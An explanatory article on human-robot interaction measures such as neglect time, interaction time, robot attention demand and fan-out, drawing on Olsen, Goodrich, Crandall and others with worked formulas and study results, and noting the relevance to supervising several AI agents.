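# Neglect tolerance, interaction time and attention demand: measuring the work of supervising robots and AI agents

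## What problem do these measures address?

Neglect tolerance, interaction time and attention demand measure how much of a person's time a partly autonomous machine takes up. They come from human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together. Such a machine works alone until its work slows, goes wrong or stops, and then its supervisor (the person who instructs, watches and corrects it) has to come back and help. If it needs half a minute of help after each hour of work, the supervisor can get a lot of other work done in between. But a machine that needs that much help after every ten seconds of work takes up most of the supervisor's time, even if it seems capable while it runs.

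### A robot that stops at obstacles

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use a toy world to explain the problem. A robot stands in one corner of a field and a target in the opposite corner, with trees and rocks between them. The supervisor gives the robot a compass direction, and the robot drives that way until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. An odometer lets the supervisor also set a distance, so the robot can pause at a turning point before it reaches an obstacle.

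One route to the target has three straight legs. The supervisor sets the first direction, does something else while the robot drives, comes back to set the second direction, and leaves again. Ideally, each absence lasts exactly as long as the leg. In practice, the robot may drift left, get blocked by a tree and stand idle until the supervisor notices. A faulty odometer may also end the leg too early or too late. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the same robot and add a worse case, in which it overruns the first leg into a dead end of rocks and trees and the supervisor needs several extra commands to get it out.

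Returning to a neglected robot takes more than keystrokes, because the supervisor has to see where it is now, work out what it should do next and turn that into a command. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes supervision as alternating between neglecting a robot and servicing it. The robot's performance declines during neglect and may keep declining briefly after the supervisor returns, while they are still working out the situation. To keep performance above a minimum, the supervisor therefore has to return a little before performance falls that far.

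A supervisor can leave a more capable robot alone for longer. Olsen and Wood imagine a robot that bounces off an obstacle and carries on, and then one with enough vision and planning to recognise a dead end and avoid it. But the time this frees depends partly on whether the supervisor trusts the robot. Someone who distrusts its odometer will watch it until the end of the leg, and so will have no time for anything else even though the robot is working by itself.

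### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of work "supervisory control" well before anyone measured neglect. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), which reports on a US National Research Council workshop, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term rests on an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. The report's examples include power plants, aircraft, ships and factory robots. A simple one is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

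Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when needed, and learning from the experience to plan better. In the toy world, the supervisor plans a route, sets a direction, glances at the robot now and then, drives it out of the dead end, and learns to set shorter distances because the odometer runs long. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost continuously while monitoring, goes back to instructing less often, after an intervention, and revises the plan from experience least often.

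Two observations in Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 report are directly relevant to the later measures. The first is that one supervisor, working through one computer, may direct many low-level control systems, which they call "fanning out". The second is that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system *seems*. A person who doubts a reliable system may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

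Supervisory control covers a wide range between teleoperation, where a person steers the robot continuously, and full autonomy. The best-known description of this range is a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which Goodrich and Schultz reproduce in *Live Document*, the online version of their survey of the field. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out an action if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

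The scale describes who makes decisions, but not how often the supervisor has to step in. A level 5 machine might need approval once a day or every ten seconds, and those are very different jobs for the supervisor. Goodrich and Schultz mention that a mobile robot's autonomy can also be characterised by how long a person can neglect it. They add that this notion does not apply to every kind of machine intelligence. It fits a rover crossing a field better than a robot designed to hold a conversation.

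Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, had already ordered robot control modes by how much neglect each could tolerate. In their system, a teleoperated robot could be very effective but tolerated almost no neglect. A robot following waypoints did well until the waypoints ran out. The fully autonomous mode tolerated the most neglect but achieved the least, since the robot only wandered and mapped its surroundings. They argued by analogy with communication delay that engineers can design for neglect. They put the delay at about 45 minutes between Earth and Mars and half a second between their own laptop and their robot. A supervisor who turns from robot A to robot B also imposes a delay on robot A, though voluntarily. Techniques devised for slow radio links should therefore also help a robot whose supervisor is attending to something else.

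Olsen and Wood use a car and a manufacturing robot to show how widely machines differ in the human attention they need. A car rarely moves unless its driver is steering, so nobody can drive two at once. A manufacturing robot does nothing during a day of setup, then runs unattended for days or months.

Even robots described as fully autonomous need human attention. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich write that people program these "so-called" fully autonomous robots and leave them to do a job, but frequently have to reprogram or re-engineer them. Olsen and Goodrich count that re-engineering as a form of interaction, so by their measure a robot that takes weeks to program and then runs unattended for an afternoon saves no time.

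### Why attention is the thing to save

The founders of these measures wanted robots that help people get more done with the same amount of attention. Olsen and Goodrich call robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal", and wanted useful servants that "leverage human attention". Olsen and Wood write that "Autonomy is not an end unto itself" and that people want automation because it expands what they can do. On this view, a longer unattended run is worth having only if the supervisor can use the time for another task, such as looking for victims while guiding a rescue robot, or for another robot.

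Olsen and Goodrich accept that results, such as minutes to reach the target or victims found per hour, are what matter in the end. But they argue that measuring only results gives a designer little idea of what to change and can miss an improvement altogether. The toy robot has a top speed, so a better interface will hardly shorten its trip. Suppose the supervisor also has to count the bullfinches nesting in the trees along the way. If the count goes up with a new interface and the trip takes no longer, the robot is taking less attention than before, which the travel time alone would not show.

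The measures that grew out of this idea are mostly lengths of time, or shares of it:

- Neglect time is how long a supervisor can ignore a machine before its expected performance falls below the effectiveness threshold, the lowest level the supervisor will accept.
- Neglect tolerance is the machine's capacity to keep working acceptably while nobody attends to it.
- Interaction time is how long the supervisor must attend to the machine to bring it back to good performance, thinking included.
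- Attention demand is the share of the supervisor's time that one machine takes, and free time is the share left over.
- Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run at once.
- Activity time is how long a machine makes progress after a command, until it stops or receives another one.
- Interaction effort is a relative estimate of interaction time, which researchers work out indirectly because they cannot see when a person is thinking about a robot.
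- Wait time is how long a machine that needs help goes without it because the supervisor is busy or has not noticed.
- Utilization is the share of a working period in which the supervisor is busy with any task.

### Workload

Workload is an older and broader term from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes it as the burden on a person of accomplishing what a mission requires. This burden can show up as fatigue, stress, illness or accidents, and it can be high even while performance stays good. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the research and found no universally accepted definition. They sort workload measures into three main classes: self-reports, task performance and physiological signs.

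The most familiar self-report measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland based it on ratings from 16 experiments, as they describe in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. A person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and performance. Before the experiment, the person also compares the scales in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that is closer to their own idea of workload. These choices determine how much each scale counts in the overall score. Only the temporal demand scale is about time, and it measures how hurried the person feels.

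Performance measures include secondary tasks. The experimenter gives the supervisor an extra task, such as mental arithmetic, and takes better results on it as a sign that the main job leaves more attention to spare. Physiological measures track the heart, muscles, skin or brain. Robotics researchers adopted time spent, which is outside Longo and colleagues' three classes. It is easier to work with than any of them because a designer can add up the minutes that several robots need.

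An early experiment used several of these measures together. In *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, Crandall (2003) had four people with no experience of the robot drive it by joystick around the top floor of a university building while they answered arithmetic problems on the same screen. Each person drove once with direct control and once with shared control, in which the robot combined the joystick input with its own sonar readings. Crandall counted the time that problems were on the screen unanswered as time spent neglecting the robot. He also computed the entropy of the joystick movements, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steering is choppy, a sign that the driver's workload is high.

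| Average of four supervisors | Shared control | Direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent neglecting the robot | 57% | 38% |
| Driving performance (100% = fastest possible circuit) | 85% | 63% |
| Arithmetic problems attempted per minute | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Arithmetic problems answered correctly | 83% | 74% |
| Joystick entropy | 0.46 | 0.70 |

All four people preferred shared control, and on average it also did better on every other measure. But one of the four neglected the robot for 63% of the time under shared control and 62% under direct control, even though their joystick entropy was much lower with shared control (0.35, compared with 0.63) and their driving performance was higher (86%, compared with 60%). One driver in a study of four is weak evidence, but the two systems took nearly the same share of this person's time and probably required different amounts of effort.

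Hart cautions more generally that watching for a rare event can impose an extremely high workload because it is boring, even though it looks undemanding. A supervisor who watches a reliable robot all day in case it fails may be exhausted by the end despite hardly touching the controls.

### Where the measures came from

Most of the early work came from one group at Brigham Young University in Utah. In 2001 its members were sketching curves of effectiveness against neglect. They had two small robots and planned to have people count down from 3,653 by sevens while driving one of them. Between 2002 and 2005 they took measurements. Crandall and Goodrich ran a study with 40 people to compare three ways of guiding a robot through a maze. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich used such measurements to predict how well one person would do with three robots,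 then checked the predictions against actual results. Olsen and Wood studied fan-out with simulated robots, partly because the experiment would have needed fifteen real ones.

Armed forces also wanted to know how many machines one person could supervise, because uncrewed aircraft often needed several people each. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) describes a growing effort to invert that ratio, so that one person could direct several aircraft. Many experiments had tested how many a person could handle in particular settings, but planners lacked a model that would predict the number in advance. Measures based on time were an obvious candidate for building one. In 2017 researchers applied the measures to planning assistants, software that helps people with tasks such as booking travel. Anyone who runs several AI agents at once now faces the same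 question.

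## How are neglect time and interaction time defined and measured?

Both times come from graphs of a robot's moment-to-moment performance. Crandall and colleagues draw one curve for when the supervisor ignores the robot and another for when the supervisor attends to it. They then choose the lowest performance they will accept and read the two times off the curves.

### The two curves

To draw either curve, researchers need to measure the robot's performance at each moment, not just the time it takes to finish the job. For a robot crossing a maze, Crandall and colleagues divide the progress it makes towards its goal by the progress it could make at top speed. Their simulated robots could travel 30 inches a second, so a robot that gets 15 inches closer to its goal in a second scores 0.5. A robot that drives away from its goal scores below zero.

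They measure distance along the shortest route through the maze. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can quickly get closer to its target in a straight line while driving into a dead end it will have to back out of. Measured along the shortest route, that robot is getting further away. But this measure needs a complete map, which is much harder to get in a collapsed building than in a simulator.

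The first curve, neglect impact, plots expected performance against the time since the supervisor turned away. In his 2003 thesis, Crandall called this curve neglect tolerance, but he and his colleagues later used that name for neglect time and interaction time together. The curve drops almost vertically for a robot under joystick control, stays flat for a fully autonomous one, and slopes downwards for robots in between.

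A slope may seem odd for the toy robot described earlier, which drives at full speed until it meets an obstacle and then stands still. On any single leg its curve is a step, from full performance to none. Olsen and Goodrich get a slope by averaging over many legs, because the distance to the next obstacle varies. For a robot like this:

Expected performance after *t* seconds = full performance × probability that the robot is still moving after *t* seconds

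So a point halfway down the curve means that the robot has a 50% chance of driving normally and a 50% chance of having stopped, not that it is driving at half speed.

The second curve, interface efficiency, plots expected performance against the time since the supervisor turned back to the robot. It tends to stay flat or keep falling for a few seconds while the supervisor works out what the robot is doing, then climbs and levels off at a peak. Its shape depends on the screen and controls as well as the robot. In Crandall's extreme example, the interface describes nearby obstacles in text, so the supervisor must read the description and picture the scene before steering around anything.

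In Crandall's model, the neglect curve depends on the complexity of the surroundings and the time since the supervisor left. The recovery curve also depends on complexity, and on how long the supervisor was away. Crandall assumes that every interaction returns the robot to peak performance, so the neglect curve does not depend on how well the last interaction went. In *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003) caution that their neglect curves may be wrong for a robot whose supervisor left too soon.

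### Choosing the threshold

The effectiveness threshold is a horizontal line across the graph, and its height determines both neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time ends where the neglect curve would cross the line. Interaction time is how long the supervisor then takes to bring the robot back to peak effectiveness. Crandall and colleagues measured this as the average time supervisors spent on a robot after ignoring it for exactly the neglect time.

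A published neglect time means little without the performance threshold used to calculate it. Suppose a robot runs for 60 seconds on average before it gets stuck, and its running times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Its neglect time is 60 seconds if the supervisor accepts half of full performance, but only 40 seconds if the supervisor insists on 84%.

A higher threshold brings the supervisor back sooner and, up to a point, raises the robot's average performance over the whole cycle of neglect and attention. A lower threshold allows longer absences, but correcting the robot may then take longer. Crandall calculated average performance at a range of thresholds for a robot that took one instruction per junction. In a simple maze, the robot performed best when the supervisor spent about half the time on it, and only slightly worse at 30%.

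An average is also a poor guide when a single failure would be serious. Crandall and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could instead ask to be "90% confident that the robot won't fail". In the made-up example, this requirement would cut the neglect time to about 34 seconds.

### Harder environments and switching back

A robot gets stuck sooner where obstacles are closer together. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the size of the area does not matter, so a field with thousands of trees gives the same neglect curve as a small one if the trees are equally far apart.

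Crandall rated the complexity of mazes from 0 to 1, combining the number of junctions with the amount of clutter. For the robot that took one instruction per junction, expected performance at a complexity of 0.2 fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds of neglect. At a complexity of 0.6, performance started at about 0.42 and fell to nearly zero within 12 seconds. Interaction time also rose with complexity. Crandall's explanation is that the robots carried out commands badly in complex mazes, so supervisors stopped trusting them and watched them for longer.

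These figures probably make the effect of complexity look neater than it is. Crandall estimated clutter partly from how often the robot changed direction and speed. A struggling robot does both, so its poor performance can raise the complexity rating.

The seconds a supervisor loses when switching back to a robot also reduce its neglect time. This makes little difference if the robot can run unattended for ten minutes. But Crandall found that the robot taking one instruction per junction had no neglect time left at some of the higher levels of complexity, because any neglect would have let its performance drop too far.

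Supervisors do not always take longer to recover after a longer absence. With that same robot, Crandall found that recovery looked much the same after 10, 20 or 30 seconds of neglect, once the first four or five seconds had passed. He concluded that supervisors were reading the situation off the screen rather than relying on memory. With robots that followed a list of waypoints, supervisors spent about as long on them after 40 seconds away as after 20, but considerably longer after 60. By then a robot had often reached its goal and needed a new route, whereas earlier visits were often just a quick check. Interaction time measured after one length of absence may therefore be wrong for another.

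### The four parts of interaction time

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into at least four parts:

1. Monitoring and selection: looking over all the robots and deciding which one needs help next.
2. Context switching: finding out again what that robot was trying to do and what has gone wrong.
3. Problem solving: working out what it should do now.
4. Command expression: using the controls to tell it.

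They note that ordinary desktop software mostly involves only problem solving and command expression. The first two parts of interaction time arise because the supervisor has been looking at something else.

Shortening one part of interaction time, such as selecting a robot, can lengthen another. Olsen and Goodrich compare selection to the job of a security guard who watches many cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard spends no effort on choosing but may miss an intruder. If it shows the camera that has picked up the most movement, it will keep showing trees on a windy night. Similarly, a system that selects the robot making the least progress will keep choosing one with a broken wheel, which the supervisor should probably abandon. Automatic selection may also slow context switching, because the supervisor doesn't know why the system chose that robot.

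Context switching is harder when the screen shows only part of the scene. A supervisor who looks through a robot's front camera has to remember, or look up, what is beside and behind it. Supervisors of several kinds of robot also have to recall what each kind can do. Olsen and Goodrich think context switching is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are.

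Problem solving depends more on the task and the robot's intelligence than on the number of robots. An interface can help by suggesting a route, although a bad suggestion is a distraction. To give the command, the supervisor may have to translate "go around the tree" into a heading and a distance because the controls accept nothing else. Olsen and Goodrich say that most of the effort of giving a command goes into this translation and very little into moving a mouse.

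Nearly all of this happens in the supervisor's head, so it is very hard to time. Researchers can log clicks and keystrokes, but these cover only command expression, which Olsen and Wood found to be a minor part of interaction time when people ran several robots. Someone looking at the screen without touching anything may be planning a route or daydreaming. Eye trackers can detect some differences between mental states, but Olsen and Goodrich considered them impractical in many places where robots are useful.

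Crandall avoided the problem by letting people attend to a robot for as long as they liked and click a "Done" button when they finished. The resulting times include silent thinking as well as clicks. But his software decided which task came next, so the supervisors never had to choose a robot, and his interaction times leave out most of the first part. They also leave out any thinking people did about a robot while another task was on the screen. Olsen and Wood gave up on timing interaction directly and used interaction effort instead.

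### Two ways to measure neglect time

Neglect time looks easier to measure, because a robot's movements are visible. Olsen and Goodrich describe two methods. In the first, which needs no supervisor, researchers put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes progress before it arrives or gets stuck. The average time depends only on the robot and its surroundings, so a designer can use it to check whether a new sensor has made the robot more capable.

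When Olsen and Wood compared these figures with video recordings of people using the robots, they found that the method consistently overestimated neglect time. They identified three reasons:

- People often stepped in early. The robot could have driven on until it reached a dead end, but a supervisor who saw the dead end coming turned it away beforehand.
- People did not trust the robot to deal with small obstacles, so they gave it short, easy goals that it soon completed.
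- The researchers had no good measure of how much of the robot's running time overlapped with the time the supervisor spent on it, which does not count as neglect.

The second method is to time real use, which gives activity time. The supervisor may be watching the robot for part of it, so Olsen and Wood relate it to the other two times as follows:

Activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

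Overlap is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is moving. If a supervisor spends 10 seconds on a robot that is moving for half of that time, then leaves it alone for 20 seconds, the robot's activity time is 5 + 20 = 25 seconds. Activity time was much easier to measure than neglect time, and Olsen and Wood found that it agreed better with the number of robots people kept going.

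The drawback is that activity time depends on the person as well as the robot. Two people with identical robots will get different results if one is more nervous. A recent experiment shows how much the person can matter. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

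The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the 5 with a lot. The more experienced people tended to give the robot time to recover on its own. One of them said afterwards that it might have recovered if they had waited longer. To test whether the help had worked, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention. The robot explored about as much ground after a novice's intervention as it did with no help, and more after interventions by the other two groups. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help.

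So if novices had supplied the timings, this robot would have seemed to need attention sooner than it did. The size of the difference is uncertain, because only five people were highly experienced and the statistical test seems to treat each person's four runs as runs by four different people. But the robot behaved identically for everyone, so its behaviour cannot explain why the groups stepped in at different times. Crandall and colleagues had already advised researchers to take measurements from people with the same skills as those who will do the job. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, go further and split neglect time into how long a robot can run by itself and how long a person estimates that it can.

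Researchers still time single robots in use. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which is about teaching robots hard tasks with little human help, reports 2,472 seconds of autonomous running and 21 seconds of intervention for one task, and 1,365 and 42 seconds for another. Such totals are enough to calculate the average share of a person's time that a robot takes. They do not give the neglect time, which a supervisor needs to know before planning to leave the room, because 21 seconds of help could be one long intervention or ten short ones.

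### The 2005 studies of single robots

Crandall and colleagues wanted to measure the whole neglect curve, including the part that supervisors normally prevent by stepping in. So once a supervisor clicked "Done", the software blocked access to that robot for a randomly chosen time. Meanwhile, the supervisor worked with a second robot or, if that was also blocked, answered two-digit addition and subtraction problems, so their attention was not on the first robot.

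The participants were 40 computer science and engineering students who had never driven the robots. Each did three ten-minute sessions, for a total of 120 sessions across the study, and used two of three control schemes. They worked in 20 simulated mazes of varying complexity after practising in another one.

| Control scheme | What the supervisor does | Sessions | Length of forced neglect | Performance after 30 seconds of neglect |
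| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | Steers with a joystick while the robot avoids obstacles | 15 | 10 seconds | Zero or close to it |
| Point-to-point | Tells the robot what to do at the next junction | 48 | 5 to 30 seconds | Zero or close to it |
| Scripted | Places a series of waypoints on a map | 57 | 10 to 60 seconds | About 40% of capacity |

The performance figures are for mazes with a complexity of 0.35, which Crandall and colleagues describe as typical. Performance fell to zero for different reasons in the two less tolerant schemes. The teleoperated robot stopped moving. In an earlier experiment with 32 students, Goodrich and colleagues saw performance reach zero after about half a second, because people let go of the joystick to pick up the mouse. The point-to-point robot kept driving after it had carried out its instruction, but it was as likely to move away from its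 goal as towards it, so on average it made no progress. A supervisor who glanced at the moving robot could easily have thought it was doing fine.

The order was different for recovery. Teleoperated robots reached their peak much sooner than the others after the supervisor came back, and the point-to-point and scripted robots took about equally long. The scripted robots also seemed to peak at a lower level, because supervisors usually left while the robots were still turning on the spot to face the nearest waypoint on their new list. Their performance kept rising for a few seconds afterwards. The formal definition of interaction time, which runs until the robot reaches its peak, does not quite fit a robot like this, because the supervisor's work ends before the robot's performance has recovered.

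To combine the two curves, Crandall and colleagues calculated how much attention each scheme would need to keep the robot at an average of about 30% of its capacity. Teleoperation needed almost constant attention. Point-to-point control needed much more attention than scripted control.

Running a study this size for each new design is a lot of work, so Crandall tested whether a few people would be enough. He picked sessions at random from the same data, using only three people for each scheme, and smoothed the results more heavily. The schemes ranked in much the same order, and the new curves were usually within 0.2 of the originals, which is close enough to choose between very different schemes. But an error of 0.2 could halve a value of 0.4, so a small study is a poor way to set an actual neglect time.

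The simulator also made the scripted robots' task easier, because it had no sensor noise and a waypoint placed on the map always matched the same spot in the maze. Crandall warned against using the simulated figures for real robots, though he expected the general trends to hold.

Crandall and colleagues then ran a smaller study with a real robot in a condemned building, using boxes to make one simple course and one complex one. Eight students took part, all with some experience driving the robot. The researchers compared only point-to-point and scripted control, and the students played Tetris while neglecting the robot.

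In the simulator, scripted control was better than point-to-point control in almost every way. With the real robot, performance under point-to-point control still declined much faster during neglect, but it reached a higher level, mainly because the robot did not know exactly where it was. The map waypoints used in scripted control sometimes sent it to the wrong place, whereas a point-to-point instruction, such as turning left at the next junction, does not depend on the map.

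Scripted robots therefore tolerated neglect better in both studies, but they performed at least as well only in the first. Besides using a different robot, the second study had more experienced participants and gave them a different second task. Still, the cause Crandall and colleagues give is specific and would affect any robot with an uncertain estimate of its position.

### Longer neglect time without any benefit

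A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. The easiest way to lengthen it is to slow the robot down. The robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the supervisor can ignore it for longer, but the job also takes longer. Olsen and Goodrich make this point about their toy robot, and Olsen and Wood later ran simulated robots at different speeds. Multiplying speed by activity time gives roughly how far a robot travelled for each instruction.

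| Robot | Speed | Mean activity time | Speed × activity time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at obstacles | 3 | 7.21 | 21.6 |
| Stops at obstacles | 6 | 3.51 | 21.1 |
| Stops at obstacles | 9 | 3.26 | 29.3 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 3 | 13.54 | 40.6 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 6 | 9.60 | 57.6 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 9 | 5.76 | 51.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 12 | 4.42 | 53.0 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 15 | 4.04 | 60.6 |

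The slowest bouncing robot ran more than three times as long per instruction as the fastest one, yet covered about a third less ground. Activity time alone would make it look like the best of the five. Olsen and Goodrich note that it might still be very effective if the aim were to study as many rocks and trees as possible along the way.

Neglect time can also go up because the supervisor does more work beforehand. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts a formal-logic description of its world and of the behaviour the supervisor wants. It might then reason for itself and run for a long time, but writing the description could take longer than the extra running time was worth. Suppose an ordinary robot needs 20 seconds of instruction for every 2 minutes of work, and the logic-based one needs 10 minutes for every 30 minutes of work. The supervisor can leave the second robot alone for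 15 times as long, but has to spend 30 times as long instructing it.

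## How do the two times give attention demand and fan-out?

The ordinary robot needs less interaction time, but the logic-based one can be neglected for longer. Expressing interaction time as a share of the whole cycle of interaction and neglect makes them easier to compare. The ordinary robot takes 20 seconds out of every 140, about 14% of the supervisor's time. The logic-based robot takes 10 minutes out of every 40, or 25%, so it takes up more of the supervisor's time overall.

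### Attention demand and free time

Olsen and Goodrich call this share robot attention demand (RAD). If IT is interaction time and NT is neglect time, then:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

In their 2003 paper, Olsen and Goodrich use interaction effort where later papers have interaction time. They describe interaction effort first as roughly the time it takes to interact with a robot and later as a measure without units. It makes sense in this formula only as a time, because the formula also contains neglect time, which is in seconds or minutes.

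Free time is the rest of the cycle:

Free time = 1 − RAD = NT / (IT + NT)

A robot that needs 2 minutes of attention and can then run alone for 10 minutes has an attention demand of 2/12, or 1/6. The supervisor's free time is the remaining 5/6. In an hour, the supervisor visits the robot five times, spends 10 minutes on it in total, and has 50 minutes for other things.

Attention demand and fan-out depend only on the ratio of the two times. A robot that needs 12 seconds of attention after every minute alone also has a demand of 1/6, but its supervisor gets the 50 free minutes in each hour one minute at a time. A minute may be enough for answering short messages but is probably useless for writing a report.

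The same calculation works with total times. For the two tasks timed in *Reverse to Advance*, attention demand comes to about 0.8% and 3%, assuming the robot needed attention only during the recorded interventions. If someone was also watching it the whole time, the actual attention demand was close to 100%.

Attention demand also leaves out how well the robot works. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, therefore add two averages to the two times: the robot's performance while the supervisor attends to it, and its performance while the supervisor is away. Over a whole cycle, each average counts in proportion to its share of the time:

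Average performance = RAD × performance during interaction + free time × performance during neglect

If the robot in the example works at 50% of its capacity during interaction and 80% during neglect, it averages 1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 80% = 75%. A second robot could have the same attention demand but do half as much work.

### Fan-out

Now suppose the supervisor uses the free time to run more robots of the same kind. Each one takes 1/6 of the supervisor's time, so six of them take all of it. In general:

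FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the formula with a timeline on which visits to other robots fill the first robot's neglect time. In the example, the supervisor attends to robot A from minute 0 to minute 2, spends 2 minutes each on B, C, D, E and F, and returns to A at minute 12, after leaving it alone for exactly 10 minutes. With a seventh robot, the supervisor would return to A at minute 14, and every robot would spend 2 minutes of each round below the threshold.

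In the last form of the formula, NT / IT is the number of *other* robots the supervisor can attend to during one robot's neglect time, and the 1 is that robot itself. The result is often not a whole number. If the interaction time were 3 minutes, fan-out would be 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3. The supervisor could run four robots, with one minute to spare in each 13-minute round. Crandall and colleagues treat fan-out as an upper bound on team size.

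Doubling the neglect time has the same effect as halving the interaction time. But an improvement that looks small as free time can look very large as fan-out:

| Interaction time (minutes) | Neglect time (minutes) | Attention demand | Free time | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 17% | 83% | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 9% | 91% | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 91% | 11 |
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 95% | 21 |

Someone with one robot and other work to do gains little from the first row to the last, since most of their time was already free, but someone who wants to run as many robots as possible can run more than three times as many.

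A higher fan-out doesn't always mean the team gets more done. Nehme and Cummings point out that the threshold guarantees a minimum performance from each vehicle, but the equation doesn't measure how well the whole system performs. Suppose six robots average 80% of their capacity. Lowering the threshold might stretch their neglect time from 10 minutes to 18 and raise the fan-out to 10, while average performance drops to 40%. The team's total output would then fall from the equivalent of 4.8 robots at full capacity to 4.

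### Activity time and overlap

Olsen and Wood use a different formula, with activity time (AT) in place of neglect time:

FO = AT / IT

The two formulas differ by at most one robot. Activity time, as before, is O × IT + NT, where O is the overlap. Dividing by IT gives:

FO = NT / IT + O

O is 1 if the robot works throughout the interaction, which gives the same result as before, and 0 if it stands still throughout, which makes fan-out NT / IT. For the robot with an interaction time of 2 minutes and a neglect time of 10 minutes, fan-out is 6 with full overlap, 5.5 with half and 5 with none.

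Overlap matters most when neglect time is short compared with interaction time, as Olsen and Wood's examples of a car and a factory robot show. The car has an overlap of about 1 and almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. The factory robot has an overlap of 0. If it runs for 30 days after one day of setup, its fan-out is 30 by Olsen and Wood's formula and 31 by the earlier one, a negligible difference. But if a machine had as little neglect time as the car and an overlap of 0, its fan-out would be about 0 instead of 1, because it would move only during that brief neglect time.

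The first formula gives one more robot than Olsen and Wood's because it counts all the robots that the supervisor can look after, while theirs counts only those working on average. Suppose the robots in the example stand still whenever the supervisor attends to them. The supervisor can keep six in rotation, because each needs 2 minutes out of every 12, but at any moment one of the six is standing still and five are working. Olsen and Wood's formula can also give a value below 1, as it did for the fastest of their robots that stopped at obstacles (0.89). The first formula can't, since neglect time is never negative.

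### Counting the robots at work

Because AT / IT is an average number of active robots, researchers can estimate fan-out by counting them. Olsen and Wood gave each supervisor many more robots than anyone could reasonably use, counted the active ones at regular intervals, and averaged the counts.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose the supervisor has N robots and is never idle. Each visit takes IT, so a full round takes N × IT, and that is how long each robot waits from the start of one visit to the start of the next. During that time it works for AT. The share of time it spends working is therefore AT / (N × IT), and the average number working is:

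N × AT / (N × IT) = AT / IT

Team size cancels out of the average number of robots working. With full overlap, the robot in the example has an activity time of 12 minutes. With 18 such robots, the supervisor gets to each one every 36 minutes, so each works a third of the time, and on average six are working. With 30 robots, each would work a fifth of the time, and the average would still be six.

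This holds only if there are enough robots to keep the supervisor busy. With four robots, the supervisor could keep all of them working and have 4 minutes free in every 12. The count would be four, which reflects only the size of the team.

The alternative is to try teams of different sizes and find the point where another robot no longer improves the result. Olsen and Wood considered this a more direct measure of what extra robots contribute, but thought it would take far too long, because each team size needs many runs and a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. The count needs only one team size. Its drawback is that the surplus robots add to the supervisor's work, because the supervisor has to look through all of them to find the next one to help. Olsen and Wood accepted this because they mainly wanted to compare designs.

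### Working back to interaction time

The formulas also work in reverse, which is how researchers estimate the interaction time that they cannot observe. Rearranging them gives three routes:

- From free time: IT = NT × (1 − free time) / free time
- From neglect time and fan-out: IT = NT / (FO − 1)
- From activity time and fan-out: IT = AT / FO

In the example with full overlap, these come to 10 × (1/6) / (5/6), 10/5 and 12/6, which all equal 2 minutes. The three results agree less well when they come from measurements. Nobody can observe free time directly either, so Olsen and Goodrich use the score on a secondary task instead. Suppose a supervisor solves 18 sums a minute with no robot to look after and 12 a minute while running the example robot. The score is 2/3, and the first route gives an interaction time of 5 minutes rather than the true 2. Having to stop and restart the sums may also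 have slowed the supervisor down.

Olsen and Goodrich therefore call the result interaction effort and treat it as a relative measure. A researcher who measures two interfaces in the same way can tell which takes less effort, but not how many minutes either takes. Olsen and Goodrich also warn against comparing estimates made by different methods.

### Teams of different robots

Fan-out applies to robots that are all alike. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the robots' attention demands must add up to no more than 1. A team that exceeds this limit cannot work, because it needs more time than the supervisor has. A team within the limit can still fail if one robot needs help again before the supervisor has finished with the others.

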